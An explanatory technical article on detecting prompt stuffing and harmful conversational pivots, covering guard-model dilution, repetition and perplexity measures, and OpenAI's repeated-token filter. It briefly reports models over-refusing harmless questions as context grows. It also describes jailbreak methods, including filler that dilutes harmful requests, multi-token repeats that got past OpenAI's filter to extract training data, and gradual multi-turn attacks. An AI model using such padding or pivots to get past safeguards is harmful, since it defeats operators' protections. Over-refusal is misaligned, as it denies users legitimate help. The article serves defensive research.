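# Detecting Repetitive or Irrelevant Prompt Padding and Conversations That Turn Harmful

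## What prompt stuffing is and what a filter can measure

Prompt stuffing means adding bulk text that a request does not need, so that a language model, or the filter that protects it, handles the request less carefully. It is one kind of jailbreak, an attempt to get past a model's refusals. Another kind starts with a harmless conversation and turns it toward dangerous help at a point called the harmful pivot. The defence against stuffing flags inputs that are unusually repetitive or irrelevant, while the defence against the second kind follows a conversation and looks for the pivot. Both depend on assumptions about how attackers and ordinary users behave, and some of those assumptions are less reliable than others.

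A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. Its context window is the most tokens it can read at once. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that these windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 to 2 million in xAI's Grok 4 Fast, or roughly from a few pages to a shelf of novels. Large-scale stuffing became possible only with that growth. Each message from the user or the assistant is a turn, and earlier turns normally stay in the window as later ones arrive.

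Developers train their models to refuse requests for seriously harmful help. Because this training is imperfect, many operators add a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an openly available guard for inputs and lists several ways an operator can handle a flagged request before the main model writes anything, including blocking it, logging it, or sending it for further review.

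### Where a check can sit

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such safeguards, sorts them by when they act. A check on the user's input can stop a harmful request before the main model does any computation, but it must judge the request without seeing the answer. A check inside the model reads the internal signals the model produces as it processes the text. This normally requires access to the model's inner workings, which customers renting a closed model do not have. A check on the answer has the best evidence of harm but acts last, since it must wait for some output. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six stages, adding training the model, rewriting the user's prompt and revising a finished answer.

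Large deployments combine these positions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that screens every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals. Flagged exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with an external classifier. The classifiers examine the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless without the question.

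Wang and colleagues also separate checks by whether they apply to single tokens, a whole prompt or response, or an entire session. A detector can find stuffing in one long input, but it needs the earlier turns to find a pivot, because a pivot is a change from those turns.

### Repetitive and irrelevant bulk

Prompt stuffing can be repetitive or irrelevant, and the two call for different measurements. Repetitive padding is highly redundant, meaning that much of it could be predicted or rebuilt from the rest. A filter can measure this from the text alone, without knowing what the user wants. Irrelevant padding could be removed without changing what the user is asking or what a good answer would be. To detect it, a filter must first identify the request, which is much harder than measuring redundancy.

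Redundancy and irrelevance can occur separately in ordinary use. A server log may repeat the same line thousands of times and still be relevant, perhaps because the user wants to know how often the line occurs. A chapter of a novel pasted in front of a tax question is irrelevant but has little redundancy. Neither property makes a text harmful. Someone who pastes a forty-page contract and asks about one clause has sent a lot of irrelevant text by this definition, but has a sensible reason, since finding the clause is tedious.

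In prompt injection, unlike stuffing, instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, replace the user's instructions. The blog essay *"Disregard that!" attacks* attributes the weakness to sharing a context window with other people, whose text the model may treat as a command. In stuffing, the user is normally the attacker, and the filler need not contain any instructions. Flooding differs from both because its purpose is to waste the operator's computation, and it succeeds even if every answer is harmless. *BenchOverflow*, a benchmark of plain-text prompts that provoke excessively long output, also treats its subject as distinct from prompt injection and jailbreaks. A length limit or a spending cap may deal with flooding, but it does much less about a stuffed prompt that fits comfortably inside the context window.

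### How much filler weakens refusals

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless, meaningless or repeated filler can weaken a model's refusals. The evidence is limited to open models from 2024, chiefly Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is covered in an appendix. The effect rose and fell as prompts got longer. The filler tests also included an instruction meant to weaken refusals, so they do not show what filler does by itself.

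The effect may depend on which models are tested. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened harmful material supplied by the user while leaving its meaning almost unchanged. The rate of harmful responses hardly changed for most of the models tested, including Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but it rose considerably for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Much of the evidence in Kim and colleagues' study also comes from Llama models, so part of the effect may be specific to that family.

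Newer evaluations give mixed results. Hadeliya and colleagues added filler to tasks for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work with software tools. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed consistently high. Grok 4 Fast refused less as the filler grew, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. The rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. The lower refusal rate did not mean that the model completed more harmful work, because with the most filler it could no longer do the tasks, and its score on harmless tasks had also fallen to zero.

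Refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of safety on long inputs, and they mislead in both directions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested several models on harmless questions with a false premise and found that they refused more often as the context grew, which made no one safer. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% to 89.6%.

A more useful measure is the share of harmful requests that a model does not fulfil, whatever form its response takes. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) measured this for 15 models up to GPT-5.2 in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* One of their control conditions placed a plainly stated harmful request inside long, unrelated text. The models left 100% of the requests unfulfilled without the surrounding text and an average of 95 to 96% with it. Most of the models lost a few points or none, but one fell to 55%. The scoring is lenient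 because it counted partial help as safe and marked a response unsafe only when the automated judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that filler alone defeats the refusals of recent models in general. It does seriously weaken some of them, and an operator would have to test a model to find out whether it is affected.

### Guard models and the measures of error

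Prompt stuffing appears to impair guard models more than the main models. Describing the difference requires three measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The first two are calculated from the actual numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and precision from the number of flagged cases, so they can change independently.

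Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) illustrate this with figures in *LongGuard*. They placed short labelled samples, some harmful and some harmless, inside growing amounts of neutral text and had 15 guard models classify them. The table applies their reported rates for one model, Llama Guard 3, to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless inputs.

| | Shortest inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 6,614 | 1,450 |
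| Harmful, missed | 3,386 | 8,550 |
| Harmless, flagged | 788 | 175 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,212 | 9,825 |
| Recall | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| False-positive rate | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 89.4% | 89.2% |

For the shortest inputs, recall is 6,614 out of 10,000 and precision is 6,614 out of the 7,402 cases flagged. On the longest inputs the guard misses most of the harmful cases, yet precision has barely moved and there are fewer false alarms than before. An operator who watched only those two numbers would see a filter in good health. (The precision in the table also depends on the equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs; in real traffic attacks are rare, which lowers it a great deal.)

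All 15 guards, including Llama Guard 3, had lower recall on the longest inputs than on the shortest. The drop averaged about 50 percentage points and ranged from about 15 to about 86. The share of harmless samples correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether length itself lowers recall. In a control set, they filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample, which makes the input longer without diluting the harmful content. Average recall fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points with neutral filler. Most of the drop in recall therefore comes from dilution, in which the harmful text becomes a small share of the input. Measurements inside six of the guards fit this explanation. The harmful text's share of attention, the set of weights that governs how much each token counts toward the verdict, fell by a factor of three to five as attention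 shifted to the filler.

Guards that read a model's internal signals instead of words have the same difficulty. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard that summarises an input as a single list of numbers taken from inside a model and compares it with stored examples. The guard got worse on long inputs, and one reason the paper gives is dilution, meaning that a single summary of several thousand tokens retains little of one unsafe sentence.

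False-positive rates also depend on the data used to measure them. The 7.9% in the table comes from samples drawn from benchmarks for guard models, which are not ordinary traffic. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial in which its flags had no effect on users. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the system's false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%. Most detectors produce a risk score between 0 and 1 and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

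### The two arguments

Redundancy detection is appealing mainly because of the results on dilution. As filler accumulates, an ordinary guard gets weaker, but a measure of the filler itself should get stronger.

1. Stuffing needs bulk: the added text must be large in relation to the request.
2. Cheap bulk is repetitive or irrelevant.
3. Ordinary users seldom send such bulk.

Conclusion: a filter that flags unusually repetitive or irrelevant inputs will catch most stuffing and disturb few ordinary users.

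Premise 1 has reasonable support for guard models. Chen and colleagues found that recall on user prompts fell from 73.7% when the harmful text made up at least half of the input to 31.7% when it made up almost none of it. The support is weaker for main models, because the effect varied unevenly with length in Kim and colleagues' tests. Premise 2 describes an attacker who does not know about the filter. An adaptive attacker, who knows or learns how a defence works and adjusts to it, has a reason to use better filler, and language models have made fluent, varied text very easy to produce.

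Premise 3 looks the weakest, because applications add bulk even when users do not. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and attaches them to the user's question before the model sees it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that attaching five documents changed the verdicts of input guards in around 14% of cases on average for harmless questions, and about as often for unsafe ones. Harmless documents pushed verdicts toward "safe", which reduced false alarms but also hid unsafe content. The bulk that weakens a guard can therefore come from the product itself, without an attacker, and a filter that flagged all such bulk would also flag the product's normal operation.

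The argument for recognising pivots does not mention bulk at all.

1. The harmful request must appear somewhere in the conversation.
2. It differs measurably from what came before.
3. Harmless conversations seldom turn that way.

Conclusion: a detector that compares each turn with the conversation so far can recognise the pivot, ideally before the model answers it.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that the safety of a model's replies fell from near-complete in the opening turns to roughly 45% as hostile conversations went on. The simulated user's messages were often safe later in those conversations, but the safety of the model's replies did not recover to match. The paper treats this as evidence that safety depends on more than the latest message, though it does not claim that the accumulated conversation is the only cause. A filter that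 reads only the newest turn would miss any effect of the earlier ones.

The premises are still open to challenge. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful question into several milder ones, so there may be no single turn that contains the request described in premise 1. They also describe attacks that change direction gradually, and premise 2 is much less plausible for these than for abrupt pivots. Premise 3 is open to challenge because harmless conversations change subject constantly, and some turn to alarming subjects for good reasons. For example, a parent who has been asking about cleaning products may suddenly need to know which ones are poisonous. The following sections test both sets of premises, starting with repetition, the easiest property to measure.

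## Repetition and how to measure it

If a sentence appears fifty times in a row, one copy and the number fifty are enough to restore the whole text, so about 98% of it is redundant. Grammar and habit make many words predictable, so ordinary prose is redundant too, though much less so. A filter therefore has to look for text that is unusually redundant for its kind, which requires a baseline for each kind of text.

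Exact repetition uses the same words in the same order. Near-repetition keeps a template and changes some of its fields, as a form letter does with the name and address. Repetition of meaning makes the same point in different words. A program can find exact copies by comparing strings. It must allow for some differences between the strings to find templates, and it needs a language model to find paraphrases.

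### Counting repeated runs

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

distinct share = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

A program moves through the text one word at a time, adds each new run of words to a table, and calculates the ratio at the end. It needs only one pass, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

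If a sentence of 12 different words is repeated 50 times, the text has 600 words and 598 three-word runs, since the last two words cannot start one. Only 12 of the runs are distinct, one for each starting point in the sentence, so the distinct share is 0.02. In varied prose of the same length, nearly every run would be new and the share would be close to 1.

Now suppose one word near the middle differs in every copy, as a timestamp does in a log. Three runs in each copy include that word, which makes 150 distinct runs. The other nine are the same in every copy, so the total is 159 distinct runs, or a share of 0.27.

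| | Fifty exact copies | One word changes in each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the most frequent sentence | 50 | 1 |
| Distinct single words | 12 of 600 (0.02) | 61 of 600 (0.10) |
| Distinct three-word runs | 12 of 598 (0.02) | 159 of 598 (0.27) |
| Distinct five-word runs | 12 of 596 (0.02) | 257 of 596 (0.43) |
| Distinct seven-word runs | 12 of 594 (0.02) | 354 of 594 (0.60) |

Eleven words in twelve are still copies, so the text is almost as redundant as before. Yet a filter that looks for identical sentences would find fifty of them in the first text and none in the second. Exact matching misses more repetition as the run gets longer, because a longer run is more likely to include the word that changed. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, tested an n-gram filter on 50 looping model outputs (not prompts), and it caught 68% of them with three-word runs but only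 36% with seven-word runs.

The right-hand column of the table also describes an ordinary log. The measure depends only on the repeats, so a log and padding with the same structure get the same score, and any threshold that flags the padding also flags the log.

Shorter runs of words are less affected by small changes, but they recur in all writing. English has a limited stock of phrases such as "one of the", and longer texts reuse more of them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds up the distinct shares for runs of one to four words, so the highest possible score is 4. A set of news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64 despite containing no padding, while human-written summaries averaging 52 words scored 3.16. The paper concludes that scores for texts of different lengths are not meaningfully comparable.

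A filter can avoid this by dividing a long input into segments of equal length and scoring each one separately. This also keeps a short repetitive passage from being averaged out in a long document. But a passage copied into two distant segments looks new in both.

### Word frequencies and compression

Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words. If p(w) is the share of the text that consists of the word w, then

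H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

where the sum runs over all the different words. A program counts each word, turns the counts into shares and adds up the terms, again in a single pass. A low value means that a few words account for most of the text.

The fifty copies have an entropy of log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, because each of the 12 words makes up a twelfth of the text. A single copy has the same entropy, so the measure is useful only when compared with the maximum possible at that length, which is 9.23 bits for 600 different words. If one word changes in each copy, the entropy is 4.06 bits, still far below the maximum.

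Entropy also ignores word order. Shuffling all 600 words would destroy the repeated sentence but leave the entropy unchanged. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written continuations of about the same length. Their entropy was broadly similar, but they differed more clearly in how far they could be compressed, because compression responds to order as well as frequency.

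Compression programs such as gzip work by removing redundancy, so the size of the result is itself a measure:

compression ratio = compressed size ÷ original size

gzip replaces a stretch of text that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier copy, then assigns shorter codes to frequent symbols. Fifty exact copies shrink to little more than the first one. If a word changes in each copy, every copy also costs the few bytes needed to store the new word and resume the pattern. The ratio therefore rises slightly, where a search for identical sentences would fail completely. (Some work turns the fraction upside down, including the formula in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, so that a high number means a redundant text.)

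Compression takes little compute and needs no language model. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also found that it correlates closely with most of the slower n-gram scores, at least on news summaries from six models, so an operator gains little from computing all of these measures.

Deciding what ratio should count as unusual is harder. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human text averaged 0.54 and machine text 0.59. The ratio for the news articles in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* works out to about 0.38, but that study joined its texts together before compressing them, which gives the program more earlier text to match. The studies also disagree on whether people or models write more redundantly. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found human text easier to compress, while Hadad and colleagues found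 model text easier to compress. An operator would have little reason to expect a threshold from either study to work on prompts.

Hadad and colleagues also measured how the compression ratio changed as documents got longer. It levelled off for human text, while model-written text kept getting more compressible after about 20 sentences. People now paste a lot of model-written text into prompts, so a filter with one fixed threshold may treat a long model-written report as more suspicious than a human one of the same length.

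A variant from the same study looks particularly suitable for a filter. If C(x) is the compressed size of an earlier passage x, and y is the passage that follows it, then

conditional ratio = (C(x followed by y) − C(x)) ÷ size of y

This measure shows how much new information y adds to x. A segment that repeats earlier material adds almost none, so the measure can locate the repetition within an input. Hadad and colleagues used it to compare human and model writing, but its usefulness for detecting stuffing is untested.

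gzip has an awkward limit for this purpose. It looks back over only the last 32 kilobytes, or five to six thousand English words, so it cannot connect two copies that are further apart. That was adequate when context windows were small. Other compression programs look back much further but use more memory. No general compressor recognises a paraphrase, unless the new version happens to reuse the old words.

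### Templates and paraphrases

A program can mask changing fields by replacing every number, date or identifier with the same placeholder before counting, which turns the right-hand column of the table back into the left-hand one. This works only when the fields have a recognisable form, so it misses a changing word that looks like any other word.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) extends the idea by replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and compressing the resulting sequence. This captures repeated grammar even when the words change. But ordinary sentences share much of their grammar. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, the part-of-speech sequences of news articles and summaries compressed to less than a fifth of their original size, while the words themselves compressed to roughly two fifths. Because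 normal text already compresses so well this way, padding stands out less.

MinHash, which Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for finding duplicate web pages, estimates the overlap between two segments without comparing them word by word. It starts from the set of distinct three-word runs in each segment:

overlap = number of runs found in both segments ÷ number of runs found in either

The program then uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each run into an apparently random number, and keeps only the smallest number from each segment. Every run in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the probability that the two segments have the same minimum equals their overlap. Repeating this with, say, 128 hash functions gives each segment a signature of 128 numbers, however long the segment is. The share of positions where two signatures match estimates the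 overlap with a standard error of at most 0.044. The program can sort parts of the signatures into buckets to find likely matches without comparing every pair.

For the log in the worked example, the result depends on how the log is divided into segments. Two single lines that differ in one middle word share 7 of 13 distinct runs, an overlap of 0.54. Two ten-line segments share only 9 of 69, or 0.13, because the changing words produce many new runs. A threshold of 0.8, which is reasonable for copied web pages, would miss the repetition in both cases. An operator would have to mask the changing fields before comparing segments or accept a much lower threshold.

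An audit in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) shows that masking causes errors of its own. Human reviewers judged 81 model outputs without seeing a repetition detector's results, and found 44 repetitive. The detector, which standardises list entries before comparing them, caught 36 of the 44 and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37. In four of the five false alarms, standardising had reduced structured lines to nothing, so different lines looked the same. The fifth was a long row of separator characters. The eight misses were repeated blocks that were too long for the detector or varied too much between copies. A second, stricter detector raised one false alarm but missed 18 repetitive outputs. The sample came from tests designed to produce loops, along with some controls, so the error rates would not carry over to prompts, though the same kinds of error probably would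 because prompts often contain tables, separators and lists.

Repetition of meaning requires a different sort of measure. A sentence-embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and its training places sentences with similar meanings close together. The usual comparison of two lists, u and v, is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products, and the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes. Identical lists score 1. A filter can average the score over all pairs of sentences and treat a high average as a sign that the text keeps repeating the same point.

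A text of 50 sentences has 1,225 sentence pairs, and one of 5,000 has about 12.5 million. If only the average similarity is needed, the program can skip the pairwise comparisons by scaling each of the m lists to length 1 and adding them up to get a total S. The average is then (|S|² − m) ÷ (m(m − 1)). Running the embedding model on every sentence takes longer than the comparisons and makes this measure far slower than compression.

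The score is also hard to interpret, because sentences in a lease will resemble one another even if none repeats another. A related score, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of individual words, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found it of limited use. It stayed between 0.667 and 0.702 for all nine kinds of news text tested, from full articles to summaries by different models. None of that text was padding, so the difference could still be larger for a paragraph paraphrased a hundred times. But the narrow range suggests that BERTScore may not distinguish padding from ordinary documents on a single subject.

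### OpenAI's repeated-token filter

A simple form of at least one of these measures has been used in production, for a somewhat different purpose. In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that repeated single tokens could make OpenAI's ChatGPT models stop writing conversationally and reproduce parts of their training data, including personal information. Around the same time, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated one token too often.

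Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, report that the new filter was too narrow. They worked on security at Dropbox, which had been investigating repeated text since April 2023, when it found that such text could lead models to disregard their instructions. In January 2024 they found that repeated sequences of more than one token still produced the effect despite the filter, and Dropbox recovered memorised training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

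The gap came from counting tokens as if each were a complete unit. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often split one word into several, and the same word can be one token or three depending on whether a space comes before it. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) reports the same problem in looping models. Searching only for adjacent matching tokens could miss the actual cycle, but allowing matches to be several tokens apart was enough to give a stable result.

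Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed them as vulnerabilities, and by 29 January its filter was blocking the multi-token repeats that Dropbox had used. OpenAI also added a server-side time limit on requests, although it did not accept Dropbox's report of very slow requests as a bug.

The repair took only five days, but the new filter still searched for repeated strings. One user's experiment in *Repetitive prompt error 400*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggested that the filter reacted to short repeating units but not to a longer phrase. This was a single test of an old model, but it fits the general pattern in which each version of a filter covers the form of repetition already demonstrated and an adaptive attacker looks for another.

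It is unclear whether the filter still exists. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Error codes*, a guide for developers, had no entry for repetition. It listed only a general error for requests that are malformed or lack a required parameter. The missing entry is weak evidence that OpenAI has dropped the filter, because developers complained about the lack of documentation when the filter was certainly running. The guide also doesn't cover other providers. A developer who sends repetitive data to a commercial model may learn of any such rule only by triggering it.

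### Repetition in ordinary use

The case for redundancy detection rested on the assumption that ordinary users seldom send large amounts of repetitive text. This may well be true of people who type questions into a chat window, but it is much less plausible for people who paste in files and for software that sends requests automatically.

Logs are the clearest exception, for the reasons given above. Code repeats licence notices, imports and long blocks of similar definitions, and tests are often copies of one another with a different value in each. *RepetitionCurse* (2025) points out that code can also have very low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Tables repeat separators and category names in every row. A legal form may attach the same qualification to a dozen clauses, because someone could argue that a change in wording meant a change in meaning.

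Lyrics are repetitive by design. A song with three different 60-word verses and a 40-word chorus sung four times has 338 three-word runs. If only the chorus repeats, 224 of those runs are distinct, a share of 0.66, which is well below that of normal prose but well above that of the log. Translation files, which list the phrases of a program or website in two languages, are likely to score lower than the song because each entry carries the same labels and markup, and many entries differ by only a word. A translator's request for a model to check such a file would therefore match the pattern the filter is designed to detect.

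Developers have reported repetition errors when nobody had typed the repetition on purpose. In *openAI API Error*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer got the error while extracting information from scraped web data. A second was summarising speech transcripts in which the transcription software had filled quiet stretches with long repetitive strings. A third traced the error to documents with large amounts of blank space, and a fourth was running an evaluation whose prompts were nearly identical. These explanations are the developers' own, and nobody from OpenAI confirmed them.

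Some blocked users could not easily have known what was wrong. Yadav, in *Server responded with a status 424 in Azure Open AI*, describes asking a model on Microsoft's Azure service about medical insurance, using a search index of documents. Some wordings of the question triggered the repetition error and others did not. The error message told the user to try a different prompt, but the likely cause was that some wordings retrieved repetitive documents.

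*Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History* describes a filter that blocks a user's messages because of what the model wrote. If a user asks the model for a repetitive reply, that reply becomes part of the conversation history and triggers the filter on the user's next message. Every later message carries the same history, so it is blocked too until someone removes the repetitive reply. A filter that checks the whole conversation needs to distinguish the user's text from the model's, at least so that it can report which one triggered it.

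These complaints prove that false alarms occurred, but not how often. The closest thing to a rate comes from *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, in which a developer ran about 100,000 inputs in files of 10,000, and 2 of the 10 files (20%) failed. If one flagged input is enough to fail a whole file, as few as two of the 100,000 inputs may have been flagged, a rate of 0.002%. The thread doesn't contain enough information to determine the actual rate per input.

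Nobody appears to have published the false-positive rate of a repetition filter on real prompts. The closest controlled test is in *LaCache* (2026), a study of attacks on semantic caches, which save answers and reuse them when a similar question arrives. It set an n-gram filter's threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless queries, so that 95% of them fell below it. On 500 pairs of harmless paraphrases, the paper's performance score fell from 1.00 to 0.98. The filter barely affected the attacks, whose scores fell from 0.80 to 0.79 and from 0.94 to 0.91, but those attacks relied on plausible-looking text rather than bulk. The test is therefore weak evidence of how such a filter would perform against stuffing. Its harmless queries were also pairs of paraphrased questions, which are very different from the logs and spreadsheets that cause most false positives.

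A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about one harmless input in twenty if traffic resembles the sample. That is a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in the trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Blocking inputs for repetition would need a far stricter threshold.

### Thresholds for each kind of content

An operator could instead set a separate threshold for each kind of content. A simple program would sort inputs, or segments of them, into kinds such as prose, code, logs and tables, then compare each one with harmless examples of the same kind. With thresholds of 0.5 for prose and 0.1 for logs, the log in the worked example would pass with its score of 0.27, and the fifty exact copies, which score 0.02, would fail under either threshold.

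McMillin, Wood and colleagues (2024) report in *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* that Dropbox wanted a guard whose sensitivity each product team could adjust. Dropbox planned to tune detection for each use and to look for false alarms caused by different data structures. A company that knows which product sent a request knows a good deal about the content and may not need to classify it. The post shows that Dropbox considered this tuning worthwhile, but it gives no false-positive rates, so we can't tell from it how much the tuning helped.

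The method needs many examples. If a filter flags none of 3,000 harmless logs, its true false-positive rate on similar logs is probably below 0.1%, and confidence in a lower rate would take proportionately more logs. A large operator can easily collect thousands of logs, but may find it harder to collect thousands of translation files in each format. Separate thresholds reduce false alarms for honest users by being more lenient on some kinds of content, but this also gives an adaptive attacker an incentive to disguise padding as the kind with the most lenient threshold.

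### Removing duplicates before the safety check

Besides blocking prompts, an operator can use a measure of repetition to remove duplicates before the guard model reads the text, then send the original to the main model if the guard finds nothing wrong. Honest users would notice no difference, because the main model would still have the full text. For example, it would still give the right answer when asked how often an error occurs in a log.

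The procedure is straightforward:

1. Split the input into lines or sentences.
2. Calculate a hash of each one, so that identical lines get identical numbers.
3. Keep the first copy of each line, in its original order, with a count of how many there were.
4. Run the guard model on what remains.

If a 30-word request accompanies the fifty exact copies, removing the duplicates raises the request's share of the input from about 5% to 71%. Given the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured, this should recover some of the guard's lost recall, and it would also save computation. This inference combines two separate facts and needs a direct test on padded inputs.

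Companies already recommend similar cleaning for other reasons. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* advises developers to remove repeated context from their prompts to stay within usage limits. McMillin and colleagues traced some of the false alarms from Dropbox's guard to user input that its products had not cleaned properly, and passed them to the product teams to fix. One developer in *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns* got past the error just by deleting a word that had repeated many times in a row. All three were trying to get harmless requests through, so their experience is evidence about false alarms and costs, not about catching attacks.

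Near-duplicates are riskier to remove than exact duplicates. If the program keeps only one line from each template, it discards the fields that changed in the other lines, and those fields may contain the harmful content. The guard would then approve a text that differs from the one the main model receives. Keeping every changing field and deleting only the fixed words around it would avoid this, but the guard's input would be longer and disjointed. A simpler precaution is to remove only exact duplicates, run the guard on both the original and the shortened version, and act if it flags either. When the input is highly repetitive, the second check adds little computation because the shortened version is brief. Two checks also give two chances of a false alarm, so the operator would have to measure the combined false-alarm rate instead of assuming that it equals the guard's usual rate.

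## Why surprising text is a different signal from repeated text

The measures of repetition compare a text with itself. Perplexity compares it with the predictions of a language model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a filter records the probability of the token that actually came. If pᵢ is that probability at position i in a text of n tokens, then

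perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. When every token has the same probability, perplexity is 1 divided by that probability.

| Probability of each token | Perplexity | Text that might score this way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | A sentence repeated many times |
| 0.05 | 20 | Ordinary prose |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | A random-looking string |

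Researchers designed perplexity filters to catch unnatural strings, which have high perplexity. Repeated padding has low perplexity, and fluent but irrelevant prose has about the same perplexity as most of what people write. A filter that flags only high perplexity therefore misses both kinds of padding.

Some newer detectors use entropy to measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. The formula is the same as for word frequencies, but p is now the probability that the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and ten others 0.001 each. The entropy is 0.08 (using natural logarithms) whichever token follows. The negative log-probability, often called surprise, is 0.01 if the likely token follows and 6.9 if one of the others does. Perplexity, unlike entropy, depends on which tokens actually follow, so it measures how well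 the model predicted them.

### What repetition does to perplexity

*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating a short sentence in the input raised the probability of its last word from 0.03 to almost 1.0, which lowers that word's perplexity from about 33 to about 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with and weaker for strings of random tokens. Repeated gibberish may therefore have higher perplexity than repeated prose.

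*Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating the last few tokens of a sentence often failed to raise its perplexity, and that more repeats made a rise less likely. The paper treats this as a defect in perplexity as a measure of quality, because repetition makes writing worse. A padding detector can use the same behaviour if it looks for low perplexity.

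Low perplexity doesn't prove that a text repeats itself, though. A model may predict a famous speech or a standard software licence almost perfectly the first time it appears, because the training data contained many copies. A model can also connect two copies that are too far apart for gzip to match, as long as both fit in its context window. GPT-2, the small OpenAI model behind one of the early filters, lacks this advantage because its window holds only 1,024 tokens.

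### Scoring by window

Suppose an input has 900 tokens of repeated padding, each with probability 0.9, and a 100-token request whose tokens each have probability 0.05. The average negative log-probability is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 3.00, or 0.39, so the perplexity of the whole input is about 1.5. The request has a perplexity of 20 but barely affects the overall figure. Even if the request were gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000, the whole input would have a perplexity of only 2.2.

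As with repetition, the remedy is to score segments (called windows in work on perplexity) separately. With windows of 100 tokens, nine score 1.1 and one scores 20 if the boundaries line up with the request. If the request falls half in one window and half in the next, both score 4.7. Shorter windows reduce this averaging but react more to single words. One surname with a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity of a ten-token window of ordinary prose from 20 to 47, but raises that of a hundred-token window only to 22.

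To find repetition as well as gibberish, the filter needs two thresholds. If it flags windows that score below 2 or above 500, it picks out the nine windows of padding and passes the request as ordinary text. A guard model can then examine the request without the padding. These thresholds are illustrative. In practice, the lower threshold would also flag many of the logs, forms and code files that cause false alarms for other measures of repetition, and neither threshold would flag a chapter of a novel.

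### The perplexity filters of 2023

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automated method for finding strings that weaken a model's refusals when attached to a harmful request. The strings were mostly gibberish, so perplexity was an obvious signal to test, and two groups tested it within weeks.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. All of those requests therefore passed the filter, which was meant to detect added strings rather than harmful requests. One version scored the whole input, while another scored windows of 10 tokens and flagged a prompt if any window was above the threshold. Both versions caught essentially all the added strings across five open models.

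Both filters also flagged many harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-input filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, and the windowed rate ranged from about 2.5% to 16% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered discarding that many legitimate requests untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

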